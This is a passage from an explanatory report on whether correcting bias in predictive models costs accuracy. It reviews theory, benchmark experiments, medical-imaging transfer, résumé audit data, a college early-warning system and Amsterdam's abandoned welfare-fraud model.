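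A developer who trains only one model has in effect picked from a set of equally accurate models without comparing them. Auerbach and colleagues cite several methods for searching this set, including one that finds the least discriminatory linear model and has applications in consumer finance. The search matters in practice under US discrimination law because a less discriminatory alternative can defeat a company's defence of its model. It won't always succeed, though. More certain predictions leave fewer borderline cases to reassign, and even a large set of equally accurate models may not include one that closes the gap.

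### Exchanging one unfairness for another

A cheap correction may also be cheap because it has moved the unfairness somewhere else. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that keeps track of this. It applies to a score that is calibrated overall, which means that among everyone with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, say men and women,

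imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (men's share of people with the outcome − men's share of people without it).

Imbalance is the difference in average score between men and women with the same true outcome. Miscalibration is the difference in how often the outcome occurs between men and women with the same score. Both are weighted sums that give more weight to categories with many people and a good mix of men and women. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), so it is smaller when the score is more accurate.

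The imperfect model from the invented bank data shows how this works. Of the 70 people it accepts, 56 repay, so acceptance amounts to a score of 0.8. Of the 130 it refuses, 14 would have repaid, a score of about 0.11. The bank can equalize the odds by accepting 12 more women who will default, with these results:

| | Original model | After equalizing the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% |
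| Mean squared error | 0.118 | 0.150 |
| Imbalance | 0.016 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.039 | 0.050 |

The correction removes the imbalance completely, but miscalibration more than doubles and the total rises. This is unavoidable under Elzayn and Goldin's equation. A correction can't change men's share of the people who repay or of those who don't, so the total changes only if mean squared error changes. A correction that doesn't change the error can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other, and one that increases the error also increases the total. Better features reduce the total. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard corrections on COMPAS, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew.

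A total of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair, because a disadvantage to women in one place can cancel a disadvantage to men in another. Accuracy here means the error of the score, which can change even when the share of correct decisions doesn't. The equation doesn't include demographic parity, and it assumes that the labels are true. For outcomes that aren't yes-or-no, such as the cost of care, a more accurate model can even have a larger total. An exchange can still be worthwhile, because wrongly denying someone treatment may be much worse than giving two groups scores that mean slightly different things.

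Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, report results for an existing method that targets demographic parity. On COMPAS, the method cut the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 28 points to 6, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. But the gap in how often those predictions were correct rose from 7 points to 15. On ACSIncome, a newer income dataset, accuracy fell from 79% to 78%, and the gap in how often positive predictions were correct rose from 23 points to 35.

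Jiang and Dobriban then tried to limit four gaps between groups to about 5 points at once: positive predictions, true positive rates, false positive rates and the reliability of positive predictions. Accuracy fell to 61% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome. A reference method that used the test answers to adjust the same scores reached only 62% and 69%, so nearly all of the loss came from the four limits themselves.

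### Conditions for a cheap correction

Theory predicts that a light-touch correction will cost little under the following conditions, most of which a developer can test in advance.

- **The changed decisions are few and borderline.** The developer can list them before using the correction and multiply their share by the average |2p − 1|. The estimates of p need to be calibrated within each group, or the forecast will be wrong.
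- **The chosen measure suits the base rates.** Demographic parity should be cheap when the groups' base rates are close and expensive when they are far apart and the model predicts well. Equal opportunity can stay cheap in both cases.
- **The target is modest.** One measure with a small permitted gap should cost much less than several measures at once. Reporting the other measures too will show whether the correction has merely exchanged one unfairness for another.
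- **The current model has room to improve.** If an alternative is fairer and no less accurate on data that played no part in finding it, switching costs no accuracy at all.
- **The labels are wrong in a way the correction can undo.** Careful reviewers can relabel a random sample, and the developer can then measure the accuracy cost on both sets of labels. If label bias explains the cost, it should shrink or become a gain on the better labels. If it stays the same, the loss is probably real.

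## What have experiments found about the cost in accuracy?

Experiments have found losses in accuracy ranging from none measurable to about 16 percentage points. Most of this variation arises because they corrected different kinds of decision, used different methods, aimed for different targets and defined loss differently. Minor corrections reduce accuracy only slightly in many systems that score people, but some methods in bias-correction toolkits reduce it more.

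### Choosing people for a limited number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) ran the most realistic test, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that can help only some of the people who need it. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, was choosing apartment buildings for safety inspections. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth programme was hypothetical and would support 1,000 funding requests from teachers on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

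In each case, a model ranks the candidates by risk and the programme selects those at the top. As in the earlier clinic example, the researchers compared recall between groups, such as white and non-white people. Ordinary models produced gaps of 50% to 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own threshold to equalize recall without changing the total number of candidates selected.

They set these thresholds on one cohort and measured the results on a later one. This tested the correction as it would be used in practice, on people whose outcomes were unknown when the thresholds were set. They repeated this on five to ten cohorts per programme.

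Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme. In Kansas, one point is equivalent to five of the 500 places. Before the correction, recall in Kansas was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the correction made it roughly equal. Five to ten cohorts are too few to rule out a small loss of precision, and a one-point loss in El Salvador would be equivalent to 100 students. But a loss of that size would be small compared with the gaps that the correction closed.

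The loss of accuracy is probably small because, as at the clinic, the people who lose places and those who gain them have similar rates of need. This is likely when places are scarce, because the threshold is then high and many people just below it are also in need.

In the Kansas data, precision hardly differed between corrected and uncorrected models at any list length Rodolfa and colleagues tried. They suspect, though, that programmes with more places would lose more accuracy, because those programmes would have to move their thresholds further to equalize recall. They also expect a larger loss where the available features predict need much less well for one group. They didn't test this, so their result is weaker evidence about a system with little information about a minority.

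A correction also has to suit the way the scores are used. The researchers trained a model with a method that penalizes unequal results between groups, then selected the 500 people with the highest scores. Recall was no more equal across groups than with an ordinary model, because the method balances the groups at its own cut-off rather than at the score of the 500th person.

### How large a loss has to be to count

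Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They applied their 17 methods to eight tasks from five datasets, using seven types of model, and ran each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times. Performance fell significantly in 53% of combinations, averaged over 11 measures, while fairness improved significantly in only 46%. Both got worse in 25% of runs.

A significant fall here is one that can be distinguished from chance over 50 runs, and it may be tiny. Chen and colleagues classed most of the falls as large, but they judged size against the variation between runs. Their test sets from the Adult dataset contained about 13,600 people. Accuracy on a test set of that size varies by roughly 0.3 percentage points between random splits, so a fall of a quarter of a point could count as large. Rodolfa and colleagues would have called the same fall negligible. The 53% therefore shows that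 accuracy often falls, but gives little indication of how far.

The figure for fairness depends heavily on the measures used. One of the four, the difference in overall error rates between groups, improved in only 24% of combinations, while the other three improved in 50% to 59%. Methods designed for one measure often made another worse. Chen and colleagues tested a method that reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The version designed for demographic parity made both that measure and accuracy worse in 1.3% of runs, but when they judged it by differences in true and false positive rates, fairness and accuracy both got worse in 22.6%. A developer who chooses a measure and then a method designed for it should therefore usually do better than the 25% figure suggests, but the version designed for true and false positive rates still failed on its own measure in 17.3%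 of runs.

Results were best on COMPAS, where the two outcomes are almost equally common, and worst on a bank-marketing dataset in which 87% of clients gave the same answer. But the correction used on the Kansas data barely reduced accuracy, even though only 12% of the people in that data returned to jail within a year.

Researchers who test their own methods tend to report better figures. *BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 31% improvement in fairness for a 0.09% reduction in accuracy. The method identifies people whose predicted outcome changes when the protected attribute is switched, and averages their scores with those of similar synthetic people from the other group. Everyone else keeps their original prediction, so a small loss of accuracy is plausible. But a 31% improvement leaves most of the gap in place, and the first part of a gap can be closed with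 the least loss of accuracy.

### The method and the starting model

Chen and colleagues found large differences between methods. Reweighting significantly lowered performance in 27% of scenarios, the fewest of any method. At the other extreme, a method called learned fair representations, which rewrites the features to hide the protected attribute, caused large falls in performance in 89% of scenarios. It also improved fairness more often than any other method, in 71% of scenarios.

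To judge whether such trade-offs were worthwhile, the researchers compared them with a deliberately crude correction that replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common label. This narrows the gap between groups by making the model worse for everyone. Reweighting, one of the simplest corrections, did best. It either beat this benchmark or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, compared with 13% for the worst method. This is good evidence for the view that bias can be corrected with little effort and no loss of performance, although reweighting made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs.

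Adjusting a trained model's decisions to equalize the odds was among the most damaging methods in this comparison. Cruz and Hardt reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained 1,000 models for each of 11 test set-ups, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. In every set-up, they could take the most accurate model, choose a threshold for each group, and match or beat the accuracy of all the other models at any level of equality.

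Two differences in design probably explain the conflict. The software Chen and colleagues used changes a model's yes-or-no decisions with certain probabilities, so it can reverse a clear-cut decision as readily as a borderline one, whereas moving a threshold changes the borderline decisions first. The software is also designed to produce exact equality, while many rival methods leave some of the gap and so lose less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt instead compared methods that left the same gap.

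Cruz and Hardt also allowed for differences between the starting models. A fairness method applied to a strong model can look better than separate thresholds applied to a weak one, even if the method itself adds nothing. To compare the underlying scores, they took each corrected model and chose new thresholds for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing. On three of their five census datasets, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. They suggest that the extra computing time some of these methods use may have helped.

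This is strong evidence about which correction to try first. It doesn't show that the correction will preserve accuracy, because even the best available method can still reduce accuracy substantially if the gap is wide. The result covers only tables of data and equal error rates, and Cruz and Hardt tested only five fairness methods besides thresholds. They also left out two of the five datasets that Chen and colleagues used. They excluded COMPAS because of serious problems in how the data were gathered, and German Credit because it describes only 1,000 people, dates from the 1970s and doesn't reliably record their sex.

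### Strict targets and more groups

Rodolfa and colleagues equalized only recall. Equalized odds is a stricter target, especially if the equality must be exact. Cruz and Hardt allowed a difference of up to five percentage points, which reduces the loss of accuracy because each group can stay closer to its own best threshold.

Each additional group adds another set of rates to equalize. On ACSIncome, the newer income dataset, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate model had a gap of 38 points between the error rates of the best- and worst-placed of four racial groups. When they included only Black and white people, the gap was 16 points. On two other datasets, on employment and moving house, the gap between Black and white people was below one point before any correction. A researcher who tested a new method on either of these two could report near-equality with no loss of accuracy, because there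 was almost nothing to correct.

Experiments with two groups may therefore underestimate how much accuracy correction would lose in practice. Chen and colleagues, for example, divided people into a privileged and an unprivileged group and corrected one protected attribute at a time. Neither they nor Rodolfa and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by equalizing results by sex and race together.

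Very small groups cause a different problem, because nobody can measure their results reliably. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group thresholds to data from eight settings, including criminal justice, lending and education. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%, so a single person can determine the largest gap between any two groups.

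When Narla counted every group, the correction seemed to widen the gap for two of the three COMPAS models. Without the groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap for all three. Leaving out small groups makes the figure more reliable, but the correction's effect on their members remains unknown.

Rodolfa and colleagues found a similar limit when they picked the best model for each racial group separately. This worked poorly for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, probably because there were too few of them to choose a model reliably. When the researchers resampled the data to raise that share above 20%, separate models did about as well as a single model with separate thresholds, so the single model was the simpler and safer choice.

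### The size of the initial gap

Narla tested 21 combinations of model and setting, and measured the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. In the 14 cases where this gap started above 20 percentage points, thresholds designed for demographic parity reduced it in 9, or in 13 when the tiny groups were excluded.

The remaining failure came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a small dataset of school students. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records used to train the model, and a random forest almost memorizes its training data. The correction widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. Setting the thresholds on held-back records instead reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Rodolfa and colleagues, and Cruz and Hardt, had set their thresholds on separate data.

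Where the gap began below 5 points, the correction widened it in three of four cases. The increases were small, the largest being from 0.9 to 3.1 points, and two of the three cases compared types of business applying for agricultural loans, not groups of people. The increases are still a reason to measure a gap before correcting it. If most of a small gap is noise, a correction has little bias to remove and may add more noise.

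In the five settings where the loss could be calculated, Narla's corrections lowered accuracy by between about zero and 15.9 points. The highest figures probably overstate the loss due to the fairness requirement. The uncorrected models used a standard threshold, but Narla chose the corrected models' thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on people with the outcome and on people without it. Changing the goal can change many decisions even without a fairness requirement. In the consumer-loan data, the share of borrowers who one model predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Narla didn't run a model with the new goal and no fairness requirement, so the two effects can't be separated.

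On law school data, a gradient boosting model, which builds decision trees one after another, lost 15.9 points of accuracy, while a random forest lost 1.0. Both closed about 96% of the gap, so closing that much of the gap on these data didn't require the larger loss.

Narla is the sole author and works independently, and two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Counting those data once reduces the 9 successes in 14 to 6 in 11 or 7 in 12. The advice to correct large gaps and leave very small ones alone is sensible but rests on few cases. A large gap makes a correction more likely to work, but it does not reduce the loss of accuracy. In theory, closing a wider gap should reduce accuracy more, and Rodolfa and colleagues' programmes show only that the loss can remain small.

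### Improving the model instead

Better information can improve both accuracy and fairness at once. Smith and colleagues studied this in US property tax, using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023. County officials estimate what each home is worth and tax it in proportion. If they know little about a home, their estimate tends towards the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

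Suppose an official values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. At a tax rate of 1%, the first owner pays 1.5% of the home's true value and the second pays 0.9%. If better data move the estimates to $110,000 and $490,000, the estimates become more accurate and the tax becomes fairer, with the owners paying 1.1% and 0.98%.

Smith and colleagues built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three features of each property and one using every available feature. The extra features significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them. Because the three-feature model was a weak baseline, they also tested adding public census data about the neighbourhood to officials' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of them. In the other 1,381 counties, at least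 one measure did not change significantly.

Property tax assessment had plenty of room for improvement, since a 2019 survey found that only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. Fairness in this setting also means that a home's tax matches its price, so a model that predicted prices perfectly would be perfectly fair. That isn't guaranteed when fairness is defined as demographic parity.

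Even in property tax, greater accuracy doesn't always bring greater fairness. Owners can appeal against a valuation that is too high. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for people with expensive homes, so valuations can become more accurate and less fair.

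Ordinary improvements to training can help with images too. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary models on seven datasets. The ordinary models often did as well or better. Randomly altering the training images, a common technique, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. Methods that add a fairness penalty during training had much clearer trade-offs between the two. Some of the reported benefits of fairness methods may therefore come from comparing them with poorly tuned models.

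In *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) tested eight routine practices, including oversampling and imputation (filling in missing values), on five datasets with one type of model, a random forest. Taken together, the practices significantly improved all three fairness measures on German Credit and none on Adult.

The researchers rated each practice by dividing the performance it lost by the fairness it gained, and recommended those with a ratio between −1 and 1. Imputation and oversampling mostly did well, but the ratio is a poor guide. A practice that lowered performance by one point and fairness by two would score −0.5 and be recommended. Undersampling was rated excellent on the Adult dataset, where no fairness measure had improved significantly. Routine data preparation is worth doing for its own sake, but these results don't show that it can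 replace bias correction.

### Conditions that keep the cost low

| Condition | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The task is to rank people for limited places | Precision changed by at most 1 point in Rodolfa and colleagues' four programmes | They equalized only recall, for one attribute at a time |
| The method changes weights or thresholds and leaves the features alone | Reweighting lowered performance least often in Chen and colleagues' tests, and thresholds matched or beat every rival in Cruz and Hardt's | Reweighting still made fairness and performance worse in 12% of runs |
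| The starting model is accurate | Cruz and Hardt got the best results by correcting the most accurate model | They tested only tables of data |
| There are few groups, and none is tiny | The gap on ACSIncome was 16 points with two groups and 38 with four | This shows how much there is to correct, not the accuracy lost |
| The target allows a small remaining gap | A tolerance of 5 points removed the need for coin tosses in an example from Cruz and Hardt | Someone has to decide what gap is acceptable |
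| The initial gap is large enough to measure reliably | In Narla's tests, correction narrowed 13 of 14 large gaps, without tiny groups, and widened 3 of 4 very small ones | There is a single author, some data appear twice, and a large gap may cost more to close |
| The developer sets thresholds on held-back data | This turned a wider gap into a near-zero one for a random forest in Narla's tests | It gave smaller improvements for two other types of model |
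| Better data or training can still improve the model | Accuracy and fairness rose together in 907 of the 908 counties where extra features significantly changed both, according to Smith and colleagues | A perfect property valuation is also perfectly fair, which isn't true of every task |

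## When does a correction improve the measured score but not people's treatment?

A correction can close a measured gap with little loss of accuracy and still help nobody. Most fairness measures are differences between groups, and a difference shrinks whether the worse-off group's results improve or the better-off group's results get worse. A correction can also narrow the gap in the test data but not among the people the model later assesses.

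### Making the better-off group worse off

Suppose a model that predicts lung cancer finds 80% of future cases among white patients but only 60% among Black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model finds 70% of their cases, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. It could then equalize recall by raising the threshold for white patients until the model finds only 70% of their cases. The model would miss ten more of every 100 cancers among white patients, and no Black patient would benefit. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, with no gain for the worse-off one, is called levelling down. In the clinic with 100 places, by contrast, one patient could gain a place only if another lost it.

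*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses a similar cancer model to argue that fairness methods often level down. These methods look for the most accurate model that meets the target, which usually means changing decisions on borderline cases in both groups.

Some invented figures show why. A bank accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. The groups are the same size, and each percentage point of repayment probability around the cutoff of 0.5 contains 1% of the men and 1% of the women. The formula from the theory above then gives these costs:

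| Correction | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept more women until the rates match | 50% | 50% | 2 points |
| Accept more women and fewer men until the rates match | 40% | 40% | 1 point |
| Accept more women and stop halfway | 50% | 40% | 0.5 points |

Refusing some of the men halves the accuracy lost to demographic parity. If the bank uses a method that minimizes this loss, it will therefore refuse them, even if it has plenty of money to lend.

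Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, including AIF360, and found that the corrections raised the rate for the worse-off group and lowered it for the better-off one. Researchers usually report only the difference between groups, which hides the drop for the better-off group.

In image recognition, a correction can make both groups worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of published methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Every method lowered the average accuracy of recognizing 13 features for both men and women, compared with the same model without correction. The gap narrowed because the group with the higher accuracy lost more.

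One explanation is that a large image network makes hardly any errors on its training photographs for either sex, so the training data contain no gap for a method to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs. A method that uses only the training data can't correct that gap directly, but it can make the network worse in general, which improves the score on most fairness measures because even a model that guesses at random has equal error rates for everyone.

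This result seems to conflict with experiments in which undersampling and data selection raised worst-group accuracy on the same photographs. Those experiments treated combinations such as blond men as separate groups and used held-back data to choose models or training records. A correction can help blond men, who are rare, while lowering accuracy for men as a whole. The result is therefore a warning about methods that ignore held-back data and about measuring only the gap.

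Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating synthetic photographs for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on held-back data. When they treated each combination of sex and feature as a group, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. When the groups were just men and women, and the model was trained on 10,000 photographs, accuracy for the worse-off sex rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in recall widened from 23.2 points to 25.0. A developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would have rejected the one that was more accurate for the worse-off sex.

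### A minimum standard for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the requirement of equality with a minimum rate for every group. For example, a hospital might require the model to find at least 75% of cancers in each group. Lowering one group's recall doesn't help meet this requirement unless it makes a gain for another group possible.

In a test on the Adult dataset, raising the minimum increased the share of women the model predicted to be high earners until it matched the share of men, which didn't fall. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. However, raising women's rate only to the level it would have reached under ordinary parity, while leaving men's results alone, reduced accuracy less than parity did. The methods ranked in the same order in the bank example.

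This demonstration used training data because test data would have made the curves noisier, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works on new people. A model can also meet a minimum rate without being useful. One that flags every patient finds every cancer, so the hospital also needs a limit on false alarms or a budget for following them up. Someone still has to decide what the minimum should be, which requires a judgment about harm that a toolkit can't provide.

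Levelling down is sometimes defensible. When someone sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the legal question was settled. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them. Both decisions treated everyone alike, but Jackson closed its pools to avoid sharing them, whereas Benton County's suspension was a temporary step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples. Lowering one group's recall just to equal another's serves no wider purpose of the kind Benton County had.

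### Moving a corrected model to another hospital

A correction that helps people in one place may not help people elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to identify an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any abnormality. They measured how much more often each model missed illness in one group than in another, then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

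On the Boston data, the results support the case for cheap correction. Ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 in how often they missed an enlarged heart. Several corrections closed this gap with almost no loss in the models' overall ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. (There was a price elsewhere. For the "no abnormality" result, fairer models gave probabilities whose reliability differed more between groups.)

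Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute tested, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race.

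A new setting can change the gap in error rates between groups because it affects some groups more than others. One ordinary model, trained on the Californian X-rays, called sick patients healthy at rates that did not differ significantly between the sexes. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model without data from the new hospital. They froze each model's features and tested how well they revealed a patient's age, sex or race. Across 42 test settings, choosing the model whose features revealed the least about these traits led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This is probably because the link between a demographic shortcut and a disease varies from place to place.

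This advice is useful but holds only on average, and removing demographic information would be a mistake where it matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer. There is also less evidence on race than on age and sex, because only one of the five outside datasets recorded race. A hospital still needs to test the model on its own patients.

### Testing against biased labels

The theory showed that biased labels can make a good correction appear to reduce performance. They can also make a poor correction look successful. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using data from an audit study, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés, comparable except for the applicant's age, to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the résumés were comparable,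 the difference is good evidence of discrimination.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a company automating its screening might. They corrected the training data by randomly deleting older applicants without a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then selected the top 16% of applicants. To measure fairness, the researchers compared how often the model selected younger and older applicants who were labeled "no callback".

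Before the correction, a random forest selected younger applicants 3.8 percentage points more often than older ones. After it, the model seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points. But the test labels were the employers' own decisions, which included the discrimination. When the researchers repaired the test labels, the corrected model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network with the same correction favoured them by 9.5 points, the paper's headline disparity of about 10%.

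To repair the labels, the researchers estimated how much each applicant's chance of a callback would rise if they were younger. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age, and gave the same number to older applicants, until the two groups' callback rates matched.

Changing labels can greatly change the measured gap even though the model's decisions stay the same. In an example from Sariola and colleagues, 100 younger and 100 older applicants have a "no callback" label, and a model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. After 20 labels in each group are corrected, 120 younger and 80 older applicants have that label. The model selected 45 and 5 of them, so the gap becomes 31 points.

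Deleting records failed because it changed the proportions without correcting any wrong labels. Qualified older applicants whom employers had rejected were still in the data as examples of people to reject. Training the random forest on repaired labels instead cut the gap from 4.2 points to 1.7, but it also lowered the model's AUC by about 0.01 from 0.576. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model lost roughly an eighth of its advantage over guessing.

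The comparison favours label repair, because the same procedure produced both the training labels and the test labels. It is also unknown which of the fictitious applicants would have been good at the job. But the main finding doesn't require a perfect repair. An employer that tests a model only against its own past decisions can't tell whether the model still repeats the discrimination in those decisions.

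### Correcting a vendor's predictions

Many organizations buy their models and can't retrain them or correct their labels. Some colleges, for example, buy early-warning systems so that advisers can contact students who are predicted not to complete their programme. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such a college could do. They built a replica of one of these systems from 168,550 student records at one college in Ontario, Canada, and tried six corrections without changing the model.

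One correction, which reverses predictions that seem to depend on gender, had these results:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students predicted to succeed, before | 96.6% | 93.1% | 3.5 points |
| Successful students predicted to succeed, after | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.3 points |
| Unsuccessful students predicted to succeed, before | 56.1% | 40.6% | 15.5 points |
| Unsuccessful students predicted to succeed, after | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 points |

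Both gaps narrowed, so a report of the differences would show progress towards equal opportunity and equalized odds. But the system never alerts advisers to struggling students it predicts will succeed, and the correction greatly increased the number of these students among both women and men. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, meaning that the metrics converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

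Two other corrections treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were a minority, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One of the corrections raised the international figure to 95.6%, but it also raised, from 56% to 77%, the share of unsuccessful international students for whom the system wrongly predicted success. This can easily happen if a correction's designer assumes that a prediction of success is always good for the student.

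A fourth correction came close to equal rates by flagging about half the students in each group, but the college's advisers could contact only somewhere between 8% and 25%.

These results come from one college, and the researchers couldn't check whether their replica made the same predictions as the college's real system. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods and chose the rule about group size. When they instead identified the disadvantaged group from the measured gap, one of the two corrections narrowed the gap between domestic and international students. A developer with full access to a model could make the same mistake, so the study doesn't prove that the vendor's control causes such failures, but it does show how little a college can do from outside. For instance, the system's label counts a student who transfers elsewhere as unsuccessful, and adjusting the predictions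 can't change that.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, which uses a commercial platform to search for and shortlist candidates. The agency lacked key information about how the platform matched people to jobs. Unequal results could also come from staff discretion, poor candidate data or employers' decisions, which correcting the model would not fix.

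### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam corrected and carefully tested Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, but still had problems with it. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag can do real harm. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city wanted to avoid disasters like those caused by earlier Dutch welfare algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the model lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights.

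Amsterdam gave journalists the code for its welfare fraud model and ran tests for them, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes. The model was trained on past investigations and used 15 features, none of them a protected attribute. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first tried the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

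The city then reweighted the training data, much as Kamiran and Calders had proposed, to weaken the link between nationality and the investigation label. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups.

Reweighting did less well on other measures. The original model was wrong 39.6% of the time when it flagged a Dutch person and 33.3% of the time when it flagged a non-Dutch person, and reweighting widened this gap. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents.

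From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, with real consequences for applicants. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but investigations increased and were hardly more likely to find a problem than those chosen by caseworkers. In November 2023 the city announced it was abandoning the project.

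Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra investigations. More than half the people in the training data were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city's reruns also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, so the comparison between test and pilot is imperfect.

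It is also unclear whether applicants would have been better off without the model. The caseworkers' decisions were also biased. For example, they wrongly investigated women more often than men. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

### Would better targets and testing have been enough?

Defenders of cheap correction can reply that these were failures of target choice and testing, and don't prove that correction is costly. This reply is strongest on levelling down, because a developer can replace a parity target with a minimum standard without extra computing, and can report each group's results as well as the difference. Narla's evaluations also support the reply, because better measurement reversed the result in all five cases where a large gap had not been reduced.

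But a better target can reduce accuracy more. In the bank example, parity without harm to men reduces accuracy twice as much as ordinary parity does. So experiments in which a parity method loses little accuracy don't show that full levelling up would lose equally little. Changing the target also doesn't remove the conflict between fairness measures that appeared in both Boston and Amsterdam.

Good testing can also be expensive. Balancing a training set takes seconds, but it took more than 40,000 fictitious résumés to show that balancing had failed to remove age discrimination. A hospital needs enough labelled X-rays from its own patients in each group to compare error rates. Figures for lost accuracy don't include these costs, which a small organization may find harder to afford than the correction itself.

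Amsterdam is the hardest case for the defenders. The city chose its fairness measure deliberately and tested the model on real applications before using it, yet the reversal appeared only in the live pilot. Better calibration would probably have reduced wrong flags, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the new bias. The pilot exposed the problem before any permanent use, though some applicants had already faced needless investigations.

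Some critics would have objected even if the correction had worked. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a feature republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Guo and Geiger (2025) report that de Koning, who worked on the project for the city, saw the model as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. De Zwart, a critic, thought it put welfare recipients' rights at risk in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. Correcting the bias with little loss of accuracy wouldn't resolve that objection, which is about whether a city should use such a model to decide whom to investigate.

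## Can bias in language models and chatbots be corrected as cheaply?

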